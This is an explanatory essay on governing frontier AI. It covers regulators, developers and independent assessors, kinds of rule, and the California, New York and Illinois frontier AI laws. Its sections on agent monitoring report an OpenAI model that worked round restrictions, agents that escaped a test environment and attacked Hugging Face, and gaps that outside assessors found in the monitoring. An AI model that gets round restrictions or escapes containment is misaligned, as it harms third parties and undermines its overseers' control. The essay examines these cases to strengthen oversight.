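# How regulation, industry expertise and independent oversight share the work of governing frontier AI

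## Who does what in governing frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models write text and software and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governing them means deciding how much harm from them a society will accept and making sure the companies building them stay within that limit. Lawmakers and regulators, the companies themselves, and outside assessors each do part of this work. All of them struggle with what policy writers call the pacing problem, which is that technology tends to change faster than the rules for it.

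*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats a system as frontier while it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. The paper uses capability because it is closer to the risk. Legislators have mostly used training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into making a model), company revenue, or both, presumably because a regulator can count them.

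A model here is the trained network alone, and a system is the model plus the software around it, such as filters, tools and a user interface. A developer is a company that trains frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues also count companies that greatly extend someone else's model, through further training or new tools, but not the many firms that only build products on a model they rent.

A control is any technical or organisational measure for keeping an AI system from causing serious harm, such as monitoring, limits on access, containment in a closed environment, or a decision not to release. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or what it tends to do. These can differ, since a model may be able to break into a server but never try. An audit is a check of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. If a company had promised to lock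 away any model that could break into a server, evaluators might test whether a model could do so, and auditors would check whether the company had kept its promise. Audits vary considerably in how much confidence they can support, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for grading that confidence.

### One control, from design to revision

An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files and visiting websites, towards a goal that somebody has set. The obvious way to control an agent is to monitor what it does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the usual method, in which software checks each action individually, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user before allowing sensitive ones.

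In March 2026, OpenAI also described a language model it used to monitor its internal coding agents. The monitor received everything an agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning, and passed the more serious cases to human reviewers. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported the company's figures for five months and tens of millions of trajectories (full records of individual agent runs). No real conversation set off the highest alert level. About 1,000 set off a moderate one, many of them from staff deliberately probing the system. The monitor also flagged everything employees had reported on their own, but this doesn't show whether it catches the cases employees miss, which are the more worrying ones.

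OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model it had trained to work alone for very long periods, and saw behaviour that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Earlier models had tended to stop when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it and sometimes found one. Each step could look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the whole sequence. OpenAI paused access to the model in response.

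For the rebuilt version, engineers turned the observed failures into new evaluations and trained the model to hold on to its instructions over long runs, which it had been bad at. They also built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session and alert the user. They then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI restored limited access and several weeks later reported that there had been no serious circumvention since.

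This is decent engineering practice but a fairly weak test. The set was small and came from failures OpenAI already knew about, a replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the people who graded the misses worked for the company, which wanted the model back in use. A second test started on 21 July, the day after OpenAI published its account. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that test AI safety measures, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring from inside the company and found gaps, which OpenAI says it has fixed but the researchers have not rechecked. They also estimated that only about 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic from the stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety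 group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. In March, OpenAI had put its coverage of internal coding traffic at 99.9 per cent. The two figures count different traffic at different dates, so they need not conflict, but anyone who saw only OpenAI's figure would have had a more favourable view of its monitoring.

### Six tasks

Several different jobs run together in that story. It helps to pull them apart, because the same party need not do them all.

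| Task | What it involves | Who did it for OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | Setting the harm, and the chance of harm, that people will tolerate | OpenAI, when it judged the remaining misses minor enough to restore access |
| Writing technical standards | Turning that limit into something an engineer can build to and an assessor can check | OpenAI, for itself |
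| Building controls | Designing and running monitors, access limits and containment | OpenAI |
| Testing controls | Finding out whether they work | OpenAI, by replay; METR and Redwood Research, from inside |
| Compelling and punishing | Making a developer act, and imposing a cost when it does not | California's attorney general, by a lawsuit still before the court |
| Revising all of these | Changing the limit, the standard, the control, the test and the law as systems change | OpenAI for the monitor; California's legislature for the law, if it chooses to |

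In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his claim that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its testing, and the company's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the case, which Bonta brought under California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, both of which long predate frontier AI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants injunctions, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 per defendant for each violation it proves. The injunctions probably matter more than the penalties,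 unless the court counts a great many violations.

OpenAI fills most of the right-hand column. It makes sense for the company to build the controls, since nobody else has the code, but that reason does not extend to deciding how much risk is acceptable. Whether a missed incident is "low-severity" is partly a technical question, but whether that level of risk is worth running concerns other people's exposure to harm. OpenAI decided this more or less by default while getting a model back into service. Any law, company policy or audit scheme can be examined in the same way, by asking which of the six jobs it does and who is left to do the others.

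### The three parties, and the bodies that fit none of them

American states have moved ahead of Congress in regulating frontier AI. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025, and New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes how, under SB 53, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. The reason for starting this way is what the report calls an evidence dilemma, in which lawmakers may entrench policies that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait. In Europe, the main instrument is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and a Code of Practice fills in the detail.

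The developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each large developer has a safety framework, its own written policy on which risks it tests for, which thresholds it sets, and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. They also have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which writes down best practices.

The independent assessors are small by comparison. METR is best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete alone. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors, whose staff work inside the company. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for attempts by models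 to subvert the controls on them during training, evaluation and internal use, and find out whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. METR will run two assessments, on alignment and on monitoring, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a specialist contractor than to an inspector, although it will also publish findings.

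Outsiders are worth having inside because of a mismatch that Brundage and colleagues describe. A company knows its own systems and has a commercial reason to think well of them; an assessor lacks the motive and, usually, the access. (Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the remedy. The mismatch is there all the same.)

Government testing institutes are hard to place in this scheme. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are state bodies, but they don't make rules or issue fines. They are best known for testing models before release, and developers have fixed problems they found. In this they resemble assessors, and they are independent of the companies but not of the government of the day. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence,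 and a government that wants a thriving AI industry, or wants the models for its own agencies, has a stake in the test results. However, a state body can draw on classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that non-profits don't have access to.

People move between these categories. By the time the Carnegie report came out, one of its authors had moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

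### When a control is current

A control is up to date when it fits the system now in use, somebody has tested it on that system, and the rule that requires it still describes the real risk. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

OpenAI's action-by-action checks failed because they didn't suit the agent they were monitoring. The limited internal release was a useful test because it used the right system and exposed the problem. A rule telling developers to monitor their agents would have described the danger well enough, but the checks suited earlier agents, which gave up at the first obstacle.

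The weak point of OpenAI's repaired monitor may be its testing. METR and Redwood Research assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was already extending it while they worked, so the latest independent test covers a version that has since changed. The repaired monitor may well suit the agents OpenAI runs today, and the company has presumably tested its own repairs, but outsiders have no independent test of the current version. Brundage and colleagues expect this to be normal for audits in the field, because a finding that was accurate when made can mislead within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

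SB 53, which requires developers to report certain serious incidents, is an example of a rule falling short. After the attack on Hugging Face, the state said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI's controls also failed in that case, but the two faults are separable. Even if OpenAI's containment became perfect, the threshold could still miss a similar breach at a company with worse containment.

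Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI itself has proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal comes close to describing what had just happened. It also fits OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which said in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A rule that applies only once a model is released will miss those risks.

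### Standards, incentives and evidence

Miles Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* divides the governance of frontier AI into the three parts named in its title. Standards are a detailed, agreed account of what counts as safe and secure enough. Incentives are the reasons a developer has to meet them. Brundage prefers a federal law with fines to a patchwork of state laws or too much reliance on the EU. He also wants pressure from insurers who charge less for better practice and from buyers and investors who insist on it, because several independent sources of pressure are harder for an industry to capture than one. Evidence is what lets a sceptic believe that a company is meeting the standard. In his account, it comes from company transparency, outside assessment and protection for whistleblowers. With that protection in place, silence from staff is some evidence that nothing is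 flagrantly wrong.

The AI Act shows how the parts work together. Its fines create the incentive to comply, the Code of Practice supplies the standards, and the debate over how much outside assessment to require is about evidence.

Testing controls falls under evidence, and compelling and punishing fall under incentives. Brundage's incentives also include rewards and market pressure, which can be easy to miss in a list built around punishment. Building controls falls outside the triad. Brundage lists technical solutions among the things it leaves out, along with processes for sharing incidents, society's resilience to misuse and accidents, and ways of knowing who the leading developers are.

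Standards fit awkwardly because they combine two of the six tasks: deciding how much risk is acceptable and writing the technical detail. That may do little harm in a mature industry such as food, where regulators have limits for contaminants and laboratories know how to measure them. In frontier AI, nobody has settled how much risk is acceptable. Unless someone with a mandate decides first, a committee of engineers that defines "safe enough" in a standard will decide for everyone.

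The triad has no separate place for revising rules and standards either. Brundage expects standards to evolve in close contact with daily practice, perhaps through an industry body or a market of private regulators. That would help when a monitoring standard no longer suits the agents being monitored, but it would not have helped with SB 53's reporting threshold, because the outdated part was a legal duty to supply evidence, which only a legislature can rewrite.

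## Why no single party can do the whole job

Few legislators know how to monitor an AI agent, and the engineers who know how work for companies that want the agent to be used. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose dividing the work. They distinguish rules, which require or forbid a specific act (a 70-mile-per-hour speed limit), from principles, which state an aim and leave the method open (a duty to drive at a reasonable speed). For frontier AI, they recommend starting mostly with principles. Developers would work out how to comply, regulators and independent assessors would watch them closely, and governments would urgently hire experts, so that the law could become more specific as good practice emerged.

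The 2024 paper lists seven assumptions on which its recommendation depends, and concedes that a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if any of them is wrong. Some of the assumptions have held up better than others since then.

### The seven assumptions

The argument starts from the premise that nobody understands the risks of frontier AI well and that they change quickly, so a detailed rule will soon be out of date. But the same ignorance can also support a blunt limit, such as a cap on training compute, because regulators can set one without understanding what a model might do, whereas a flexible duty depends on the developer's own assessment of the risk. Evidence for the premise has grown since 2024. The attack on Hugging Face came before any release and fell outside SB 53's recent reporting threshold.

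Schuett and colleagues also assume that safety practice is immature, so it is often unclear which specific measures would keep risk acceptable. A sceptic can answer that some measures are plainly good enough to require now, and that a company could use the field's immaturity as an excuse for years. They partly agree, since they think lawmakers can already list what developers must report about their models. The assumption is also somewhat weaker now that the European Union has had a code of practice for general-purpose models since 2025 and OpenAI publishes coverage figures for the monitoring of its agents. It is still unclear how good that monitoring has to be.

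On this account, developers are best placed to invent safety methods because they employ many of the leading researchers, pay more than universities do and can give staff unrestricted access to their models. OpenAI, for example, developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. But companies can share access to their models, and a law can require them to, which would remove part of this advantage. Since 2024, the view that developers are best placed has weakened for testing, because outsiders found gaps that OpenAI had missed or left open, but it has held up for building controls, because OpenAI fixed the gaps itself.

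Developers would need little oversight if their interests matched the public's. Schuett and colleagues assume that they do not, because a company in a race will spend too little on preventing harm that falls on others. The interests do overlap in part, since a company also suffers from its own disasters, as a food producer does when it poisons customers. But a third party bore the harm in the attack on Hugging Face, which if anything strengthens the assumption. Schuett and colleagues admit that the assumption doesn't settle whether lawmakers should write broad principles or specific rules. If companies can't be trusted, lawmakers may not want them interpreting a broad principle. However, a company with bad incentives will also game a specific rule, as Volkswagen did when it built diesel cars that ran cleanly in emissions tests but not on the road.

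Regulators have limited expertise and see little of what happens inside the companies. This is partly a choice, since governments could pay more for experts and demand more information. American nuclear regulators started with more of the relevant expertise because the technology came out of a military programme. The British and American testing institutes have since given governments more expertise in AI. Access to information has improved less. For example, the outside estimate of OpenAI's monitoring coverage came from assessors whom the company had let in.

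Oversight in this scheme then depends on regulators being better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Judging is often easier. Anyone who can follow a mathematical proof can check it, because every step is on the page. But a developer chooses what goes into a safety case, the structured argument it might submit to show that a system is safe enough, and the most serious problem may be one it left out. The assumption that regulators are better at judging looks like the weakest of the seven, and events since 2024 have not strengthened it. An official who had only OpenAI's own coverage figure from March 2026 would have learned nothing about the traffic outside its scope.

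Broad duties create uncertainty, and the last assumption is that frontier developers can bear it because they are few and very large. Schuett and colleagues note that principles can lead companies to comply too much or too little, depending on their appetite for risk. The most worrying companies are those that interpret "acceptable" generously. Developers can probably afford legal advice as easily as they could in 2024, but the legal uncertainty has become harder to manage now that New York and Illinois have followed California, because a developer may have to guess how several authorities will interpret similar duties.

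If regulators are poor judges of adequacy, principles lose their main safeguard, because developers interpret their own duties and nobody competent checks the interpretation. The paper treats independent assessors as a complement to regulators, but evidence since then suggests they are closer to a precondition, at least until regulators have their own specialists and the access those specialists need.

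### Two deficits

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a technical deficit as one of two failures in governing AI, meaning that legislatures and regulators do not tell developers in any detail how a system must perform. Canada's toy regulations do give manufacturers that kind of detail. A plush toy fails if a sample of its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Any manufacturer can run that test, but nobody has an equivalent for "robust" AI. "Fair" AI is even harder to test for, because there are several statistical measures of fairness and no system can satisfy them all.

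Governments have mostly looked to industry standards bodies for the missing detail, but the standards so far have been largely procedural. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, requires a business to adopt a responsible-AI policy, set objectives such as fairness, assess impacts against them and keep logs, but the business still decides what the objectives mean in practice.

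If a standards body did supply the detail, it would create a democratic deficit, because private experts would be settling political trade-offs without answering to the public. Most of the people on ISO's technical committees work for companies that will adopt the standards. The public can't easily read the standards either. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that standards on which EU law relies must be free to read, which may change this in Europe. Hadfield and Clark think better procedures would not solve the problem, because a standards body should not be making these choices at all. They contrast AI with steamboat boilers, for which the private Franklin Institute wrote safety standards in 1836. Those standards didn't need a public vote because everyone agreed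 that boilers should not explode.

People disagree about how much delay, cost and lost usefulness to accept to make AI agents less likely to break into strangers' servers, even though nobody favours the break-ins. Frontier safety therefore involves political choices, though it may look closer to boiler safety than to algorithmic bias, the example Hadfield and Clark dwell on. Handing the details to industry, the usual cure for the technical deficit, widens the democratic one, and taking them back does the reverse. Hadfield and Clark propose a market of private regulators that governments license and developers must hire. Clark works at Anthropic, which would have to hire one of these regulators.

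### Four kinds of rule

How much a regulator needs to know depends on the kind of rule it enforces. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three kinds by the stage at which government intervenes. A prescriptive rule (they call it technology-based) governs what a company does, a performance-based rule governs the result, and a management-based rule governs how the company plans. Principles are a fourth kind, although Schuett and colleagues point out that some scholars use all the less specific labels more or less interchangeably. Here is how each kind might deal with the risk that an AI agent escapes from a test and reaches someone else's computer.

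| Kind of rule | What the law might require | What the regulator must be able to do | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Test agents only on machines with no internet connection | Know which technique works | The technique goes out of date |
| Performance-based | Let no more than one test run in a million reach an outside computer | Count the escapes | Some escapes go unnoticed |
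| Management-based | Work out how an agent could escape, write a plan to prevent it, follow the plan and keep records | Judge the plan and check that the company follows it | The plan is thin, or stays on paper |
| Principle-based | Keep the risk of escape acceptably low | Judge each case on its merits | Company and regulator read "acceptably" differently |

Prescriptive rules suit an industry in which companies work in similar ways and the technology is stable. Frontier AI developers may be fairly alike, but their technology is not stable. Performance rules suit harms that a regulator can measure cheaply. If a rule allowed at most one escape per million runs, a regulator would need about three million runs without an escape to be 95 per cent confident that a model met the limit, even if every escape set off an alarm. By then the developer would probably have changed the model. Coglianese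 and Lazer see the best case for management-based rules where neither set of conditions holds, as seems true of frontier AI.

American meat safety rules divide the work between plants and the government. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which could not reliably detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to list its hazards, identify where in its process it could control them, set and monitor a limit at each point, and correct any breach. Plants choose their own limits without advance approval, but the department can inspect their records and take its own samples, and a plant that ships contaminated meat has broken the rule regardless of its plan. A frontier AI developer's safety framework is similar to a plant's plan, but there is no equivalent of the department's meat tests for the developer's models.

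Coglianese and Lazer also work out when the law need only require companies to plan. A company learns its net gain from carrying out a plan only by planning. Left alone, it plans if it expects that gain to exceed the cost of planning, and carries out the plan if there turns out to be a gain. Requiring a plan is therefore enough when the company expects planning to be a waste of money but would in fact gain from carrying out the plan. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals works like this, and about 80 per cent of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

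When following its safety plan would lose a company money, the company will shelve the plan unless the expected penalty for doing so is larger than the loss. Fixing a leaky test environment may well pay for itself, but holding back a profitable model usually won't, so a duty merely to publish a framework will have the least effect on that decision. If the law punishes companies only for breaking plans they chose to write, they have a reason to write less, so a law that enforces safety frameworks also needs to specify what they must contain.

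Of the four, principles are the least likely to become outdated. The old, general laws behind California's suit against OpenAI may cover conduct that the specific threshold in SB 53 missed, but they give the company less certainty. Complaints like OpenAI's, that the state has singled it out, are to be expected under a broad standard, and Schuett and colleagues list bias and arbitrariness among the dangers of principles.

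### Rules that a company writes and the state enforces

Enforced self-regulation is an older attempt to use a company's knowledge without relying on its goodwill. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives at large companies. One American drug maker sent three inspectors to its Australian subsidiary twice a year, unannounced, for over a week at a time, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year, with warning. Company inspectors could also slip weak samples into a laboratory's work to see whether staff noticed, which government inspectors had no legal power to do. An executive at an American drug company told Braithwaite that its officers had instructions to answer only the questions government inspectors asked, while the company's own inspectors could ask anybody anything.

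These are anecdotes, and some come from people with a reason to praise their own systems. They still support the modest conclusion that a company can often police itself better than the government can police it, but may be less willing to.

Braithwaite proposed that government require each company to write rules suited to its own circumstances. After hearing from citizens' groups, a public agency would approve the rules or send them back as too weak. It could not accept anything below a minimum set by the legislature. The company would run an independent compliance group to enforce the rules, and government inspectors would mostly audit that group. If managers overruled the group, its director would have to tell the agency or face prosecution. Breaking the approved rules would be an offence.

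For OpenAI's long-running agents, this would have meant an approved rule on when to restore access after a failure, and a compliance director with a duty to report any manager who restored it too early. It would still have needed an agency competent enough to recognise a weak rule when a company submitted one.

Ayres and Braithwaite revised the scheme for their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, which also sets out a pyramid of sanctions. A regulator starts with persuasion and, if the company doesn't improve, moves up through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking its licence. Most cases should end near the bottom because companies know that harsher sanctions can follow, but this only works if the regulator has those sanctions available. A state that does not license developers cannot suspend or revoke a licence, and the penalties that California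 seeks for each violation are small for a company of OpenAI's size.

Stricter standards can't make up for weak penalties either. Braithwaite cites a formal result by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser that tightening a standard past some point makes overall performance worse. Complying costs more, but the penalty for getting caught stays about the same, so more companies risk violating the standard.

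### The pacing problem in numbers

Hadfield and Clark's own article is an example of the pacing problem. They released the first version in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model. The journal version came out in 2026, several generations of models later.

Quantifying the lag requires a measure of how fast AI changes. A common one is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months.

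| Months between revisions | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 6 | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 24 | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 29 | about 150-fold | 18-fold |

A legislature that revises a rule every two years therefore faces a 64-fold change each time, while an engineer who updates a control every month faces a change of about 1.2-fold. The rows for six and 29 months come from nuclear power. Braithwaite reports that in 1973 the American Atomic Energy Commission took six months on average to approve a construction permit when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when an objector had full standing. The contested plants were probably harder cases. Even so, public participation, which is one remedy for the democratic deficit, can be very slow.

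The doubling time is fairly uncertain. Anthropic illustrates it with three of its own models, whose horizons rose from four minutes to an hour and a half to 12 hours in two years. That 180-fold rise is well above 64-fold, but three models from one company are too few to establish a trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the test suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that other reasonable ways of fitting the data would cut recent models' horizons by up to 35 per cent. If that cut applied in full to the newer model and not to the older one, the 64-fold rise would shrink to about 42-fold. The margin of error for a single model can also be very wide. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limitations, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from under two hours to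 over 20. The two-year rule still fails despite this uncertainty, because it would face an 11-fold change even at the old pace.

A 64-fold longer time horizon does not, however, make a system 64 times as dangerous. The horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace at a 50 per cent success rate, and METR stresses that it does not measure how long a model can work alone. Risk also depends on what a model tends to do, what it can reach and how well others defend themselves. A model might go from five-minute to 30-minute tasks without becoming much more dangerous, then become able to break into a well-defended server after a much smaller improvement. A 50 per cent success rate is also enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

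Some rules also stay useful longer than others. A duty to report serious incidents can stay sensible for decades if the legislature defines "serious" well, but a rule that names a monitoring technique can fail as soon as the next model can evade that technique. Frequent revision by the company is risky too. If it revises a control every month, it makes 24 changes in two years, any of which could loosen the control, and outside assessors will struggle to test them all.

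### The case for one strong regulator

Dividing the work lets everyone involved blame someone else. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that regulating by principles moves part of the responsibility to the companies and can leave accountability gaps. Suppose a monitor misses an attack. The developer can say that independent assessors had reviewed the monitor, the assessors can say that the developer had since changed it, and the regulator can say that no rule covered it. A single agency with enough good engineers could write the standard, test against it and punish breaches, and the public would know whom to blame.

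At first, the American nuclear regulator relied largely on concrete rules written by its own experts. From the 1990s it moved towards principles, because the detailed requirements had not prevented the Three Mile Island accident and many thought them too burdensome. In meat plants, the law kept federal inspectors present continuously, but they could not detect bacteria by smell, so more inspectors would not have solved the problem. A larger AI regulator would face similar limits as long as developers had the models, the logs and most of the people who understood them.

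The proposal is more convincing if the agency leaves developers to build the controls. Schuett and colleagues want regulators to learn to judge safety cases without outside help, and suggest that some might work permanently in developers' offices. A state agency of that kind could do much of what the private embedded assessors are starting to do, and it would have legal powers that they lack. But it could not act as a check on itself. If the same officials set the limit, approve a developer's plan and grade the results, a mistake in the limit can go unnoticed at every later stage, and they will have little reason to look for it.

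Blurred responsibility is also partly a problem of how laws are written. A law can make the developer liable for harm regardless of what an assessor concluded, make the assessor liable for what it negligently missed, and name the official who must act on a bad finding. Without that last provision, an assessor could find a serious fault and nobody would be obliged to act on it.

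## A legal minimum built on disclosure: the American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws on frontier AI. Each requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to report the worst incidents to the state. None specifies how safe a model has to be. The laws are mostly management-based rules in Coglianese and Lazer's sense. A legislature can pass such rules without first working out how to monitor an AI agent.

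Legislators passed these laws fairly quickly. California's SB 53 went from introduction to signature in under nine months in 2025. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, while several business groups opposed it or wanted changes. New York's legislature passed a different bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She proposed a near-copy of SB 53 instead, and legislators bargained some stronger terms back in, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes. Illinois moved fastest, although its SB 315 had first sat idle for about a year. A senator filed the first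 floor amendment on 11 May 2026, the Senate passed the bill 52–5 ten days later, and the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

### Who the laws cover

All three statutes use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

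Under California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, publish a short notice with each new model and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers need a framework or can face the act's civil penalties. A smaller developer that hid a critical safety incident would therefore break the act without risking a fine under it, and the same is true in New York and Illinois.

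Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argued for basing regulation on the company rather than the model, and suggested spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. Much of the risk comes from how a developer trains, secures and uses its models internally, and a compute threshold for models can go out of date as training methods change. New York moved partway towards this approach when it rewrote the RAISE Act, replacing a compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue-based one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

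The main duties apply only to companies that cross both the revenue and computing thresholds. A start-up that had raised billions but sold little would not have to write a framework, however capable its model. OpenAI would not have to apply its framework to a dangerous model it trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A threshold based on research spending would probably cover both cases, but revenue is easier to check because companies and states would argue about which research spending counts.

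### What a large developer must do

The frameworks cover only catastrophic risk. The statutes define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

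The developer has to describe its approach to ten topics, including its capability thresholds, the precautions it takes when a model reaches one, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and the danger that a model used internally will evade the developer's oversight. It publishes summaries of its risk assessments with each new model. It also sends the state a non-public summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risk from internal use.

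| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | As in California |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
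| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Agency's power to make rules | Only to accept federal equivalents | General | Only to accept federal equivalents |

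The deadlines differ in length and in when they start. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident. Under the New York State Assembly's text of the rewrite, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours can start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation.

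New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement naming its owners and a contact, and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The requirement slightly resembles a licence, except that neither law provides for an agency to refuse or revoke permission on safety grounds. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. The developers' payments give the agencies money to hire staff, which SB 53 does not provide.

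SB 53 and SB 315 protect employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Both require an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents Illinois's channel as an advance on California. SB 53 also lets an employee sue over retaliation and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without it.

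The special whistleblower protection covers only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who builds test environments might not qualify. General whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation, but it offers less protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. Many dangers fall into this category because the state laws set so few substantive limits.

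### Holding a company to its own words

Once a developer publishes the safety tests and precautions it has chosen, California can enforce them. For example, a developer's framework might commit it to testing every new model for the ability to break into servers, and to running any model that has this ability on machines with no internet connection. If staff connect such a model to the internet to save time, the company has failed to comply with its own framework. The attorney general can then sue for up to $1 million without having to show that isolation was the best precaution or that anyone was harmed.

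This improves on a voluntary promise and keeps the technical detail out of the statute. If engineers find a better way to contain agents, the company can adopt it and rewrite that part of its framework without a vote by legislators. The duty to cover internal use applies to any model above the compute threshold, including types nobody had thought of in 2025.

If the developer had instead written in its framework that it would "take precautions appropriate to the model's capabilities", it would still have described an approach, as SB 53 requires, but the attorney general would have great difficulty proving a breach. The developer could also start with the strict version and weaken it later, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't require the justification to be a good one. The legislature let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable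 and required only that it explain itself.

The penalties give companies another reason to be vague, since a company that commits to little is less likely to be in breach. But a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company that counts as large. Embarrassment and the risk that a broken promise will be used as evidence in another lawsuit probably matter more.

New York's requirement for detail is a partial remedy. A regulator there could object that one sentence about appropriate precautions is not a description "in detail", but would find it harder to object to a long and precise account of weak precautions.

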